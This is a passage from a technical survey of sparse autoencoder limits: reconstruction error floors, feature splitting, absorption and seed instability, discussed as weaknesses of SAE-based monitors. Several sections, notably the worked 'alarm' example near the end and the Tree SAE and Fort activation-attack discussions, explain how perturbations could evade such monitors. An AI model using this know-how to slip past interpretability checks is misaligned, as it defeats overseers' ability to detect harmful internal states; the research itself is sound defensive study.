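A perturbation can stay in the reconstruction error only if the dictionary misses something, and SAEs miss part of the activations even when nobody is trying to evade them. Whether a larger or better dictionary would capture what is missing depends on what it consists of.

### An error that levels off

Gao and colleagues trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-4's activations and fitted a formula to their error. With $n$ latents, $k$ of them active, the unexplained fraction of variance is about

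$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 + 0.26\ln k - 0.017\ln n - 0.042\ln k\,\ln n} + e^{-1.32 - 0.085\ln k} .$$

The second term doesn't contain $n$, so it acts as a floor. With $k = 50$ active latents, the floor is 19% of the variance, and raising $k$ to 128 lowers it only to 18%. The first term shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows. At $k = 50$, halving it takes about 46 times as many latents. At 16 million latents, the largest size trained, the formula gives 8% for the first term and 19% for the floor.

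Gao and colleagues weren't sure at first that reconstruction error should have a floor. They suggest that activations may contain structure other than sparse features, or unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary can hardly compress. What the dictionary misses can't all be irrelevant noise, because replacing GPT-4's activations with the largest SAE's reconstructions raised its loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

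The overall percentage of unexplained variance can understate how much an SAE misses. In some language models, a few enormous activation values make one direction, the first principal component, carry nearly all the variance. SAEs reconstruct that direction almost perfectly, so if its share of the variance is $w_1$, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the overall figure. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case in which SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Across the models tested, SAEs with 64 active latents missed between 12% and 33% of this remaining variance. These figures are the relevant ones for a perturbation that avoids the dominant direction.

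The unexplained fraction also varies with depth. On the task prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), it ranged from 6% at layer 0 to 53% at layer 22.

### Predicting the error from the activation

If the error were noise, it should not be predictable from the activation. Engels and colleagues tested this on the language models Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the public SAE collections Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens and dropped the first 200 positions of each passage, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions to 150,000 of these and scored the predictions on the rest by $R^2$, the fraction of variation that a prediction accounts for.

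The first regression fits a vector $a$ so that $a \cdot x$ predicts the squared length of the error, $\lVert e(x) \rVert_2^2$. Its $R^2$ was between 70% and 95% across all models, layers and SAE sizes. Simpler predictors, such as the identity of the token, the length of the activation or the number of active latents, did much worse except in the first few layers, where token identity did better. The errors of small SAEs also predicted those of large ones well, so a larger SAE mostly has high error on the same tokens as a smaller one.

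Missing features would explain this result. Suppose the error is a sum of perpendicular features that the dictionary lacks, and each feature $i$ is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$. The squared length of the error is then the sum of $s_i^2$ over the features present. The dot product of the vector $a = \sum_i s_i w_i$ with the activation is exactly that sum. Real features overlap and vary in strength, so the prediction is less exact.

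The second regression predicts the whole error vector with a matrix $B$, so that $e(x) \approx Bx$. Its $R^2$ ranged from 15% to 72% and fell as the SAEs became wider or used more latents. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the activations, so Engels and colleagues checked whether the matrix merely corrected for this. If it did, the predicted error would point almost exactly along the activation, but the cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.5.

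Error that is linear in the activation suggests that the SAE hasn't learned some directions, while nonlinear error suggests that it makes mistakes with directions it has learned. For example, if the dictionary lacks a feature perpendicular to all the others, the missing part is exactly the projection of the activation onto that feature's direction, and a projection is a linear map. If the dictionary instead contains the feature, with a threshold of 0.2, the latent stays off at a strength of 0.15 and the error is 0.15. At a strength of 0.5 the error is zero, and no linear map can produce both results.

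### Absent features, linear error and nonlinear error

To separate the two, Engels and colleagues added the prediction $Bx$ to the reconstruction and measured what was still missing:

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = 1 - R^2\big(x,\; \hat{x}(x) + Bx\big) .$$

In layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided L0 stayed the same. The total error kept falling, but a curve fitted to it levelled off above the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues therefore divide the total error, or "dark matter", into three parts. *Absent features* are the part that a large enough dictionary would learn. *Linear error*, in this narrower sense, is the linearly predictable part that would remain at any size. *Nonlinear error* is the rest. Separating the first two requires extending the curve beyond the largest SAE anyone has trained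 on that layer.

Their explanation for the constant nonlinear error starts from a weaker version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which only some of an activation is a sparse sum of features:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i w_i + \text{Dense}(x) .$$

$\text{Dense}(x)$ stands for anything that a few directions can't capture. An SAE that has learned the $m$ most common features, with estimated strengths $\hat f_i$ and directions $\hat w_i$, leaves the error

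$$e(x) = \sum_{i>m} f_i w_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \underbrace{\sum_{i \le m} \big(f_i w_i - \hat f_i \hat w_i\big)}_{\text{Introduced}(x)} .$$

Adding latents raises $m$ and shortens the first sum, but it needn't change the other two terms. If a linear map can recover the absent features and the dense part, then most of the nonlinear error comes from $\text{Introduced}(x)$, the error the SAE makes on features it has learned. A fixed L0 may keep this term constant because it forces the encoder to discard weak readings whatever the size of the dictionary. The nonlinear error fell when L0 rose, which is consistent with this explanation.

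Engels and colleagues tested the method on data with known features by treating an SAE's reconstructions as activations and passing them through the SAE again. They hid some latents to simulate absent features, added noise to the input to simulate the dense part, and added noise to the output to simulate introduced error. Their estimates of the two noise levels correlated with the true ones at 0.98 and 0.90. But the method failed when they built activations from random directions, because the supposedly constant part changed with the number of hidden features even without added noise. The three-way division therefore depends on the assumption that a model's real features are arranged like SAE latents.

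In the other Gemma layers examined (layers 5 and 19 in the smaller model, 9 and 31 in the larger), nonlinear error fell somewhat as dictionaries grew instead of staying constant, though few SAEs were available there to confirm the trend.

### Do the two kinds of error differ?

A regression can divide any vector into a predictable part and a remainder, so Engels and colleagues looked for other differences between the two. Across 329 SAEs, they repeated the length prediction separately for the predictable part (the linear error) and the remainder (the nonlinear error). A linear readout predicted the squared length of the full activation almost perfectly, and it predicted the squared length of the linear error notably better than that of the nonlinear error. By the reasoning above, the nonlinear error looks less like a sparse sum of features.

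They also trained two new SAEs, one on the linear part and one on the nonlinear part of the error left by a layer-20 SAE with about 16,000 latents. They chose that SAE because the two parts were about equal in size. The new SAEs left 59% of the variance unexplained for the nonlinear part and 54% for the linear part. A language model wrote explanations of the new latents and then used them to predict when the latents would fire. Its predictions were about five percentage points more accurate for the linear part.

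These gaps are modest. More than half the variance of even the linear error remained unexplained, so that error doesn't consist only of clean features that a second dictionary could capture. An analyst can't ignore the nonlinear error either, because when Engels and colleagues added each part of the error back to the reconstruction before running the rest of the model, each reduced the model's loss roughly in proportion to its size.

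### Better encoders and earlier layers

An encoder that picked better latents would reduce the introduced error. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) measures the *amortisation gap*, the difference between the code an encoder returns and the best sparse code a full search would find.

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) proved in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* that the gap can't be zero for the usual encoder. They assume that up to $K \geq 2$ of $N$ possible features can be active, that the features are stored in $M < N$ dimensions, and that $M$ is large enough for an ideal method to recover every sparse code. The encoder computes $N$ scores, but all are linear functions of the same $M$ numbers, so the possible score vectors fill only an $M$-dimensional slice of the $N$-dimensional space. Applying a simple function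 to each score separately can't turn that slice into every possible sparse code. The first two latents in the earlier three-latent example have this problem, since each lowers the other's score when both features are present.

The theorem doesn't give the size of the gap for a real SAE on real text. Engels and colleagues estimated it by replacing the encoder with *gradient pursuit*, a search that builds the code step by step while leaving the dictionary unchanged. With the same number of active latents, this search reduced the total unexplained variance by only 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. They suspect that it mainly fixed easy linear errors, such as reconstruction vectors that were too short.

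Given this result, a poor encoder is unlikely to cause most of the nonlinear error, but it still could. Gradient pursuit is greedy and may miss the best code. The dictionary was trained alongside the weak encoder and may have adapted to it. O'Neill and colleagues trained more powerful encoders from the start on GPT-2 and obtained more interpretable features.

Earlier layers were more useful for predicting the nonlinear error. In Gemma 2, a layer's residual stream is the sum of the previous layer's stream and the outputs of an attention block and an MLP (a simple feedforward network). Engels and colleagues predicted the error at layer 20 from SAE reconstructions of these three components. Each component explained between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error and between 6% and 10% of the total error. The layer-20 reconstruction explained 50% of the nonlinear error, but this is hard to interpret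 because they compute the nonlinear error by subtracting the same reconstruction from the activation.

### Dense and curved structure

Later work has looked for the structure that $\text{Dense}(x)$ leaves unspecified. One candidate is information that a model represents on many tokens, such as position in a sentence. Many SAEs contain *dense latents*, which are active on more than a tenth of all tokens, and researchers had wondered whether these were a training artifact. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, removed the directions spanned by an SAE's dense latents from Gemma 2 2B's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents did not have this effect, so the density comes from the activations themselves. Many dense latents form pairs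 that point in opposite directions, so the SAE uses two latents to represent one line.

These latents show that a sparse dictionary can capture some dense information, but not always in a form that a fixed label describes. Some pairs appear to track whichever topics the current text contrasts, such as casino facts and the search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare and a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues steered the model along the direction of one of these latents, its text moved towards the topic that the latent had tracked in that passage. They then asked a language model which latent of a pair each text matched. It found 2 to 5% of cases unclear when given examples from the same passage, but 53 to 80% when the examples came from other passages. A monitor that relied on one label for such a latent would often misread it, even if the dictionary's reconstruction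 error were small. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents have a consistent but very abstract meaning.

Features may also need more than one dimension. Points on a circle, such as a model might use for the days of the week, lie in a plane, but no single direction describes them. An SAE can cover the circle with many latents, each responsible for a short arc. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, worked out when this would stop a growing SAE from learning rarer features. Suppose that the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that $n$ latents reduce the error on each feature in proportion to $n^{-\beta}$. If $\beta < \alpha$, an SAE with $N$ latents learns a number of different features that grows only as

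$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)} .$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.1$, for example, a dictionary a hundred times larger finds only about 29 times as many features. In a simulation where just one feature was multidimensional, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real SAEs behave this way. When they let a multidimensional feature's points vary in distance from the centre as well as in direction, the SAEs stopped adding latents to that feature early on, and the shortfall in features found went away.

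Curvature could also produce a floor. An SAE approximates a curved surface with flat pieces, and the gap between a piece and the surface is proportional to the curvature times the squared distance from the point where they touch. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *The Geometric Wall* on 844 Gemma Scope SAEs covering all 68 layers of the two Gemma 2 models. They estimated the curvature of each layer's activations and their *intrinsic dimension*, the number of directions in which the activations vary locally. In the larger model, curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how fast error fell with dictionary size. Together, the two measures also predicted blocks of layers left out of the fit better than depth alone did.

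Curvature and intrinsic dimension are correlated in real models, so Zaher and colleagues built 150 artificial surfaces to vary them independently. Intrinsic dimension mainly determined how fast the error fell as the dictionary grew, while the error left by the largest dictionary depended mainly on curvature. SAEs reconstructed flat surfaces almost perfectly. The evidence linking curvature to a true error floor in language models is weaker, because only six Gemma layers had SAEs of enough different sizes to estimate one. More curved layers had higher estimated floors, but Zaher and colleagues leave open whether the error would persist with unlimited latents.

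### When good reconstruction recovers the wrong features

These studies examine what explains the error. Separate theoretical work examines whether an SAE that reconstructs well also finds the true features. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived an exact optimal solution for a simplified SAE that has no biases and uses the same weights to encode and decode. They assumed that features sharing dimensions form opposed pairs or regular polygons, as in the toy models of superposition. Under these assumptions, the best dictionary consists of the true feature directions, but the encoder can still give the features the wrong strengths.

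If three features in two dimensions have directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the second and third largely cancel, and the activation is $(0.5, 0.2)$. The SAE outputs strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The reconstruction is exact, but the strongest feature appears weaker than the first, and the third has disappeared. If the directions are instead 120° apart and the strengths are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE outputs 0.3, 0 and 0, and the error has a quarter of the activation's squared length.

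Cui and colleagues proved that this SAE recovers all features exactly in the limit where features are so rare that more than one is almost never active. In practice, dozens are active at once. It is uncertain how well the theorem applies to trained SAEs, because biases and thresholds change the solution and because the opposed features in the first example do cancel inside the network. But an attacker could exploit such features without any measure of error detecting it, because raising two opposed features by the same amount leaves the activation unchanged. This would matter only if something outside that layer carried the difference.

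*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives conditions on what the best possible dictionary can leave in the error. A feature can stay in the error permanently if it varies widely while each dictionary element is off. A stronger sparsity penalty loosens the conditions, so more can remain. SAEs trained on web text violated the conditions when tested on code, which suggests that the error's contents depend on the data as well as the model.

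### How much newer designs help

Training on narrower data is one way to reduce the error. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on layer 20 of the Gemma 2 models using only medical questions and answers (about 50 million tokens). On medical text, these SAEs explained 15 to 20% more variance than Gemma Scope SAEs of similar size and sparsity, and a linear map could predict less of the remaining error. This supports the view that much of the linear error consists of features that a general dictionary had no room for. However, a specialized SAE covers fewer subjects, so someone attacking a monitor built on it could switch to another subject.

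Other designs change the training or the encoder. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* removes the dominant direction before training and adds it back to the reconstruction afterwards. This cut the error outside that direction by 33.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, but only by 0.8 to 4.9% in the other models tested. *Matching pursuit* SAEs, described in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), choose one latent at a time, subtract its contribution, and then look for the best match to the remainder. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) restates a classical guarantee that this procedure shrinks the error at every step until the reconstruction reaches the closest point in the dictionary's span. That span is normally the whole space, so no perturbation could stay in the error indefinitely. But most of a random vector would still remain after 50 steps, and removing the step limit could let an attacker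 make the description arbitrarily long.

A dictionary with lower reconstruction error isn't always better. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used a toy model whose true features were known to compare a trained SAE with one built from the correct directions. When both had to use fewer latents than there were features present, the trained SAE reconstructed the data better by mixing unrelated features into the same latent. A design that reconstructs better at low L0 may therefore have reduced its error partly by making its latents' labels less accurate.

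### From natural text to an optimised push

All these figures are averages over activations that a model produces on ordinary text or images. They can be turned into an error share for one kind of perturbation. Pick two natural activations $x$ and $y$ at random and replace the first with the second, so that $\delta = y - x$. If the SAE's average error is zero, then

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e(y) - e(x) \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert y - x \rVert_2^2} = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert e(x) \rVert_2^2}{2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2} = \text{FVU} ,$$

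and if the average error isn't zero, the ratio is lower. An SAE that leaves 27% of the variance unexplained therefore sends about 27% of such a swap into its error. For a small random push, the floor worked out earlier was 98.8%.

An optimised perturbation could fall anywhere between these two values, or outside them. Optimisation maximises the change in the model's behaviour within a fixed budget. If that behaviour depends mainly on features the dictionary has learned, the perturbation should lie along their directions, and the SAE should register much more of it than of a random perturbation. If the most sensitive directions lie in the part the SAE never learned, or just below its thresholds, nearly all of the perturbation may end up in the SAE's error. Dark matter on ordinary text shows that such a perturbation is possible, but not that optimisation would produce one.

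## Comparing dictionaries: feature splitting, absorption and disagreement

An optimised perturbation that doesn't appear in the reconstruction error has to change the latents. Which latents it changes depends on the dictionary, because two SAEs can divide the same activations quite differently. This happens when they have different numbers of latents, and even when they differ only in their random seed.

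### Feature splitting

*Feature splitting* occurs when several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one latent in a smaller dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, cite an early example in which a latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text, split into three latents in a larger SAE, one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 text that encodes ordinary characters.

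In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a simpler case in a Gemma Scope SAE with about 16,000 latents. Latent 7112 fires on tokens that start with a lowercase "l", and latent 7657 on those that start with a capital "L". To detect such splits, they trained classifiers on one latent, then two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of its detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it detects). For the letter L, adding the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, while each further latent added less than 0.01.

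Feature splitting may remove the general latent. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a latent for punctuation marks that splits into latents for commas, periods and question marks. No latent then represents punctuation in general, even if the model uses that property.

Larger dictionaries also contain latents for things the smaller ones missed. To separate the two effects, Leask and colleagues moved latents between SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small. In an SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every latent of an SAE with 768. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE mostly improved its reconstruction, so they carried new information. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and the smaller SAE did much worse than the larger one on those tokens. Adding latents that had a close match in the smaller SAE mostly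 made reconstruction worse, because the SAE then counted the same thing twice, and they helped only when they replaced their counterparts.

Some replacements resembled several of the old latents. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can use six latents, two of which fire on a blue square. A larger one can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one fires. Training for sparsity favours the nine combined latents even though colour and shape are independent.

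To find out how common such compounds are, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The second SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 latents and explained 55% of the variance. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the right original latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size yields a unique and complete list of indivisible units.

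So the effect of a larger dictionary depends on which concepts a perturbation pushes towards. If only the larger dictionary has learned the concept, one of its latents captures much of what the smaller dictionary leaves as error. If the concept has just split into several latents, both dictionaries capture the perturbation, but with different latents.

### Absorption

In *absorption*, a general latent doesn't fire on some of its cases because a narrower latent represents them instead. At layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found latent 6510, which looks like a detector for words starting with S and has an F1 of 0.81. It doesn't fire on "short", but latent 1085, which tracks variants of that word, does.

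Latent 1085 also supplies the missing first-letter information. Its direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" direction found by a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations. That is about a fifth of latent 6510's similarity, but latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as latent 6510 does on other S-words. Chanin and colleagues asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off one latent at a time. Switching off latent 1085 lowered the correct letter's score by more than 6 relative to the other letters, while no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085, switching it off no longer mattered.

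Absorption costs nothing in reconstruction, which is why training favours it. Let a parent feature have direction $w_1$ and a child feature direction $w_2$, perpendicular and of length 1. The child never appears without the parent, so the activation is $w_1$, $w_1 + w_2$ or zero. Chanin and colleagues consider an SAE with two latents and a degree of absorption $a$ between 0 and 1:

$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}\big((w_1 - a\,w_2)\cdot x\big), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(w_2 \cdot x), \qquad \hat{x} = z_1 w_1 + z_2\,(w_2 + a\,w_1) .$$

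If only the parent is present, $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = 0$. If both are present, $z_1 = 1-a$ and $z_2 = 1$, and the two contributions along $w_1$ add to 1. The reconstruction is exact for every $a$. But when both are present, the sum of the latents falls from 2 to 1 as $a$ rises from 0 to 1, so a penalty on that sum is lowest at $a = 1$, where the parent's latent is zero.

Shi and colleagues point out that the proof compares only members of this family, with unnormalised dictionary directions, and doesn't establish that the best possible SAE absorbs. But normalising the directions doesn't remove the incentive. In *C²R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive the penalty for directions of length 1. In the example it becomes $(1-a) + \sqrt{1+a^2}$, which still falls from 2 to about 1.41. Full absorption also benefits a TopK SAE by freeing one of its $k$ places for another latent.

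*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* gives a more general reason. Training tends to preserve features when turning one off leaves unchanged the range of values the others can take. A hierarchy violates this condition, because turning off "starts with S" also rules out "short".

*HiPACE* (2026) uses the word absorption for a different trade-off, in which the children's latents disappear. Suppose $k$ children of one parent are active together, each adding a detail of length $\alpha$ to a shared direction, and each active latent costs $\lambda$. Separate latents cost $k\lambda$. One shared latent costs $\lambda$ but leaves an error of $k\alpha^2$, so it is cheaper once

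$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1} .$$

When the details have length 0.5, the threshold is 0.5 for two children and 0.28 for ten. These details are part of the reconstruction error, unlike in the "short" case.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They counted a token as absorbed when the probe correctly identified its first letter, none of the main latents for that letter fired, and switching off one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer. Average rates reached about 35% of the tokens that the probe classified correctly, and were higher in wider and sparser SAEs. The count misses cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the first-letter information to another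 token position. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of standard tests for SAEs, instead compares how much the main latents contribute along the probe's direction with how much of that direction the activation contains.

A latent that fires weakly can fall below an alarm's threshold. In a toy model where the parent's strength varied, the parent latent's activation was 1.00 when the parent appeared alone at full strength. When the child was also present, the activation fell to 0.22, and to zero if the parent's strength was 0.75. The child's presence still lowered the activation to 0.67 even when 5% of the child's appearances were without the parent.

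### Different seeds, different latents

Splitting and absorption are harder to manage because they can vary between training runs. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, compared SAEs that differed only in their *random seed*, the number that determines the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one to maximize the similarity within pairs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both matched those of the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared in SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on a feedforward block of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in SAEs with 32,768 latents trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller language model. Across nine Pythia SAEs, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

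Some of the unmatched latents are interpretable. One fired on definite articles and similar words in legal language, while the latent it was paired with in the other SAE was unrelated. Given that description, a language model predicted where the latent fired with a score of 0.91. So a single training run misses some concepts that another run would find.

Separate training runs agree more when the dictionary is small. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports that 93.3% of latents matched across five runs of an SAE with only 15 latents. Longer training also increases the overlap, while raising $k$ in a TopK SAE reduces it. Similarities within the Gemma Scope collection provide little evidence about agreement across seeds, because all its SAEs started from the same seed, according to what its developers told Paulo and Belrose.

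Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 96 TopK SAEs of 16,384 latents each, trained on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent, they estimated the probability that a new run would contain a similar one. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The higher agreement doesn't contradict Paulo and Belrose's result, because this study used a looser test, comparing only decoder directions, and a smaller model and dictionary. Training on ten times as much text still left about 8% of latents unstable.

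Unstable latents fire less than half as often as stable ones, and their descriptions are more often about spelling. The word "substring" appears in 39% of unstable latents' descriptions, against 11% for stable latents. Removing unstable latents hardly changed the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many to compensate for how rarely they fire. But those results are averages over ordinary text, and an attacker can choose inputs on which a rare latent matters.

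Unstable latents can still have plausible descriptions. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights instead of trained ones. The share of stable latents fell sharply, but many latents still received descriptions that predicted their activity well.

### Is the subspace stable?

*At the Edge of Understanding* uses a single SAE to measure how far inputs have moved from familiar ones. It justifies this by arguing that the subspace spanned by all the latents is consistent across dictionaries, even though the individual latents are not. It cites two earlier papers for this claim instead of testing it. One dates from 2016, years before researchers trained SAEs on language models. Jin and colleagues cite the other as work on feature spaces *across* models, which is a different question. Taken literally, the claim is also trivial, since an SAE's latents normally span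 the whole activation space.

Gerasimov and colleagues measured the *effective rank* of the unstable latents' directions, which is roughly the number of dimensions the directions use. It was 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80% for an equal number of stable latents. The main directions of the unstable latents in one SAE also accurately approximated those in another.

That overlap is less striking than it sounds, because the subspaces are so large. A random subspace with 60% of the dimensions captures, on average, 60% of a random vector's squared length. Gerasimov and colleagues compare the overlap with a random baseline only in their toy model, not in GPT-2. More convincingly, a linear classifier they trained to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE worked about equally well on SAEs from other seeds. Its F1 was roughly 0.7, while labelling every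 latent unstable would score only about 0.2. So unstable latents tend to occupy a particular region, though a very large one.

Their toy model shows how this could happen. It has 80 features in general directions and 20 that lie in one plane of a 32-dimensional space. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs found the same plane but different directions within it. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes this as an approximate freedom within a group of latents that fire together. The only exact freedoms are reordering and rescaling latents.

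If a perturbation lies inside such a plane, the subspace can show how far the activation has moved, but the names of the latents involved depend on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that every unstable latent arises this way.

### Dictionaries built to reduce the problems

Some existing designs are already more consistent across seeds, but they usually reconstruct activations less accurately. In Gerasimov and colleagues' GPT-2 tests, a ReLU SAE with about 62 active latents had 0.3% unstable latents but explained only 83.3% of the variance. A TopK SAE with 64 active latents explained 89.2%, and 9.8% of its latents were unstable. A JumpReLU SAE came close to the TopK SAE's reconstruction, with 3.4% of its latents unstable.

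Pooling avoids most of this trade-off. Gerasimov and colleagues combined the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, kept the 16,384 most likely to reappear and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. This dictionary explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. The accuracy of single-latent classifiers rose slightly, from 0.656 to 0.673, while results on two tests of how well latents isolate concepts got slightly worse. The additional training also made some latents less reproducible again, which suggests that unstable directions help with reconstruction.

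Other designs try to reduce splitting and absorption. Matryoshka SAEs train nested parts of the dictionary to each reconstruct the activation alone, so the general latents can't rely on narrower ones to represent what they miss. Jin and colleagues object that this worsens reconstruction. Their method, C²R, adds a penalty on pairs of latents with similar directions. It treats each latent's values across a batch of tokens as a vector and adds the lengths of the two vectors. This sum is usually smaller when one latent represents the whole concept than when two share it. Jin and colleagues report much less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction quality.

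Their guarantee is conditional, though, because the penalty discourages absorption only above a certain degree, which depends on how strong the parent is compared with the child's own detail. The condition held for 88.1% of 4,555 absorption pairs in their trained SAEs. At the median ratio they measured, about 82 to 1, their formula implies that the penalty stops discouraging absorption once the child's latent carries only about a tenth of the parent's strength. The parent would then activate on "short", but its reading could still be slightly too low.

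Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026), in *Tree SAE*, build the hierarchy into the encoder. Each narrow latent has a parent and can fire only when the parent fires, so a child can't fire in place of its parent. They report that these SAEs match or exceed the best existing designs on absorption and splitting. Assigning sensible parents is harder. In one of their SAEs, a latent for political words such as "Republican" fired only when a latent for times of day and weekdays did, because the time latent was weakly active on political text. The gate also gives an attacker a new target, since a perturbation that pushes a parent below its threshold switches off every latent beneath it and moves whatever they were explaining into the reconstruction error.

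### How a concept can get past an alarm

Splitting leaves a concept explained but scattered, so it is a failure of labels and coverage rather than of reconstruction. Suppose later layers respond to a dangerous request through a direction $c$ of length 1, and a large dictionary has split that concept into three latents, for requests framed as chemistry, as fiction and as computer code:

$$d_i = 0.8\,c + 0.6\,u_i , \qquad i = 1, 2, 3 .$$

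The directions $u_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to $c$ and to each other. The encoder works as in the earlier examples, with a threshold of 0.7. Any two of these latents overlap by 0.64, so each fires only in its own setting. An analyst has found the chemistry latent and set an alarm on it.

| Activation | Strength along $c$ | Active latents | Alarm | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
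| $d_1$ (chemistry) | 0.8 | first, at 1 | on | 0 |
| $d_2$ (fiction) | 0.8 | second, at 1 | off | 0 |
| $0.8\,c$ (no setting) | 0.8 | none | off | $0.8\,c$ |

The push from the first activation to the second is $0.6(u_2 - u_1)$. It doesn't change the concept's strength, and its error share is zero, so no measure of fit can detect it. An alarm on all three latents would catch the fictional request but miss the third activation, which lies below every threshold, though tracking the reconstruction error could catch it. How detectors should combine many latents is a separate problem, but a detector can't include a latent that nobody has recognised as part of the concept.

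A perturbation can also evade an alarm through absorption. Suppose the two-latent SAE above has full absorption ($a = 1$) and the alarm is on the parent's latent. The activation $w_1$ sets off the alarm. Adding $w_2$ turns the parent's latent off and the child's on, while the parent feature keeps its full strength. The reconstruction remains exact, so the error share is again zero. Someone who reads only the child latent's label, "short", has no reason to connect that latent with the alarm.

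Measuring the reconstruction along $w_1$ would solve this problem, because the child's dictionary direction includes the parent's. But someone who can edit activations could add $w_2$ to an activation without the parent. The child's latent would fire, and the reconstruction would include the parent even though the activation doesn't. Training never corrects this mistake because the child never occurs without the parent in the training data.

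None of the experiments described here measured splitting or absorption under adversarial optimisation. Chanin and colleagues used ordinary first-letter prompts, while Leask and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues compared dictionaries without attacking them. The reported rates therefore measure how often latents miss a concept on ordinary text, and an attacker would look for those misses. For example, a latent that fires on 95% of words starting with S detects them well in ordinary text but fails if an attacker picks words from the other 5%.

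## Pushing activations directly: which directions change the model's output

Someone who can edit activations doesn't have to search for text that exposes a dictionary's gaps. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much control such access gives. Fort optimised a perturbation to the activations of a prompt's first few tokens so that the model would continue with a chosen sequence of random tokens. The longest sequence that Fort could force in half of the attempts, $t_{\max}$, grew in proportion to the number $a$ of tokens whose activations the attack changed:

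$$t_{\max} = \kappa\, a .$$

The constant $\kappa$ was about 24 for the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) and over 100 for the two largest, where changing the activations of one token could determine more than a hundred later tokens. Changing the text was much less effective. In the smallest model, an attacker had to replace about eight input tokens to control one output token. Fort attributes the gap to dimensionality, since an activation vector can vary in far more ways than a token chosen from a fixed vocabulary. In the Pythia models, fixing one output token required controlling 15 to 24 activation dimensions.

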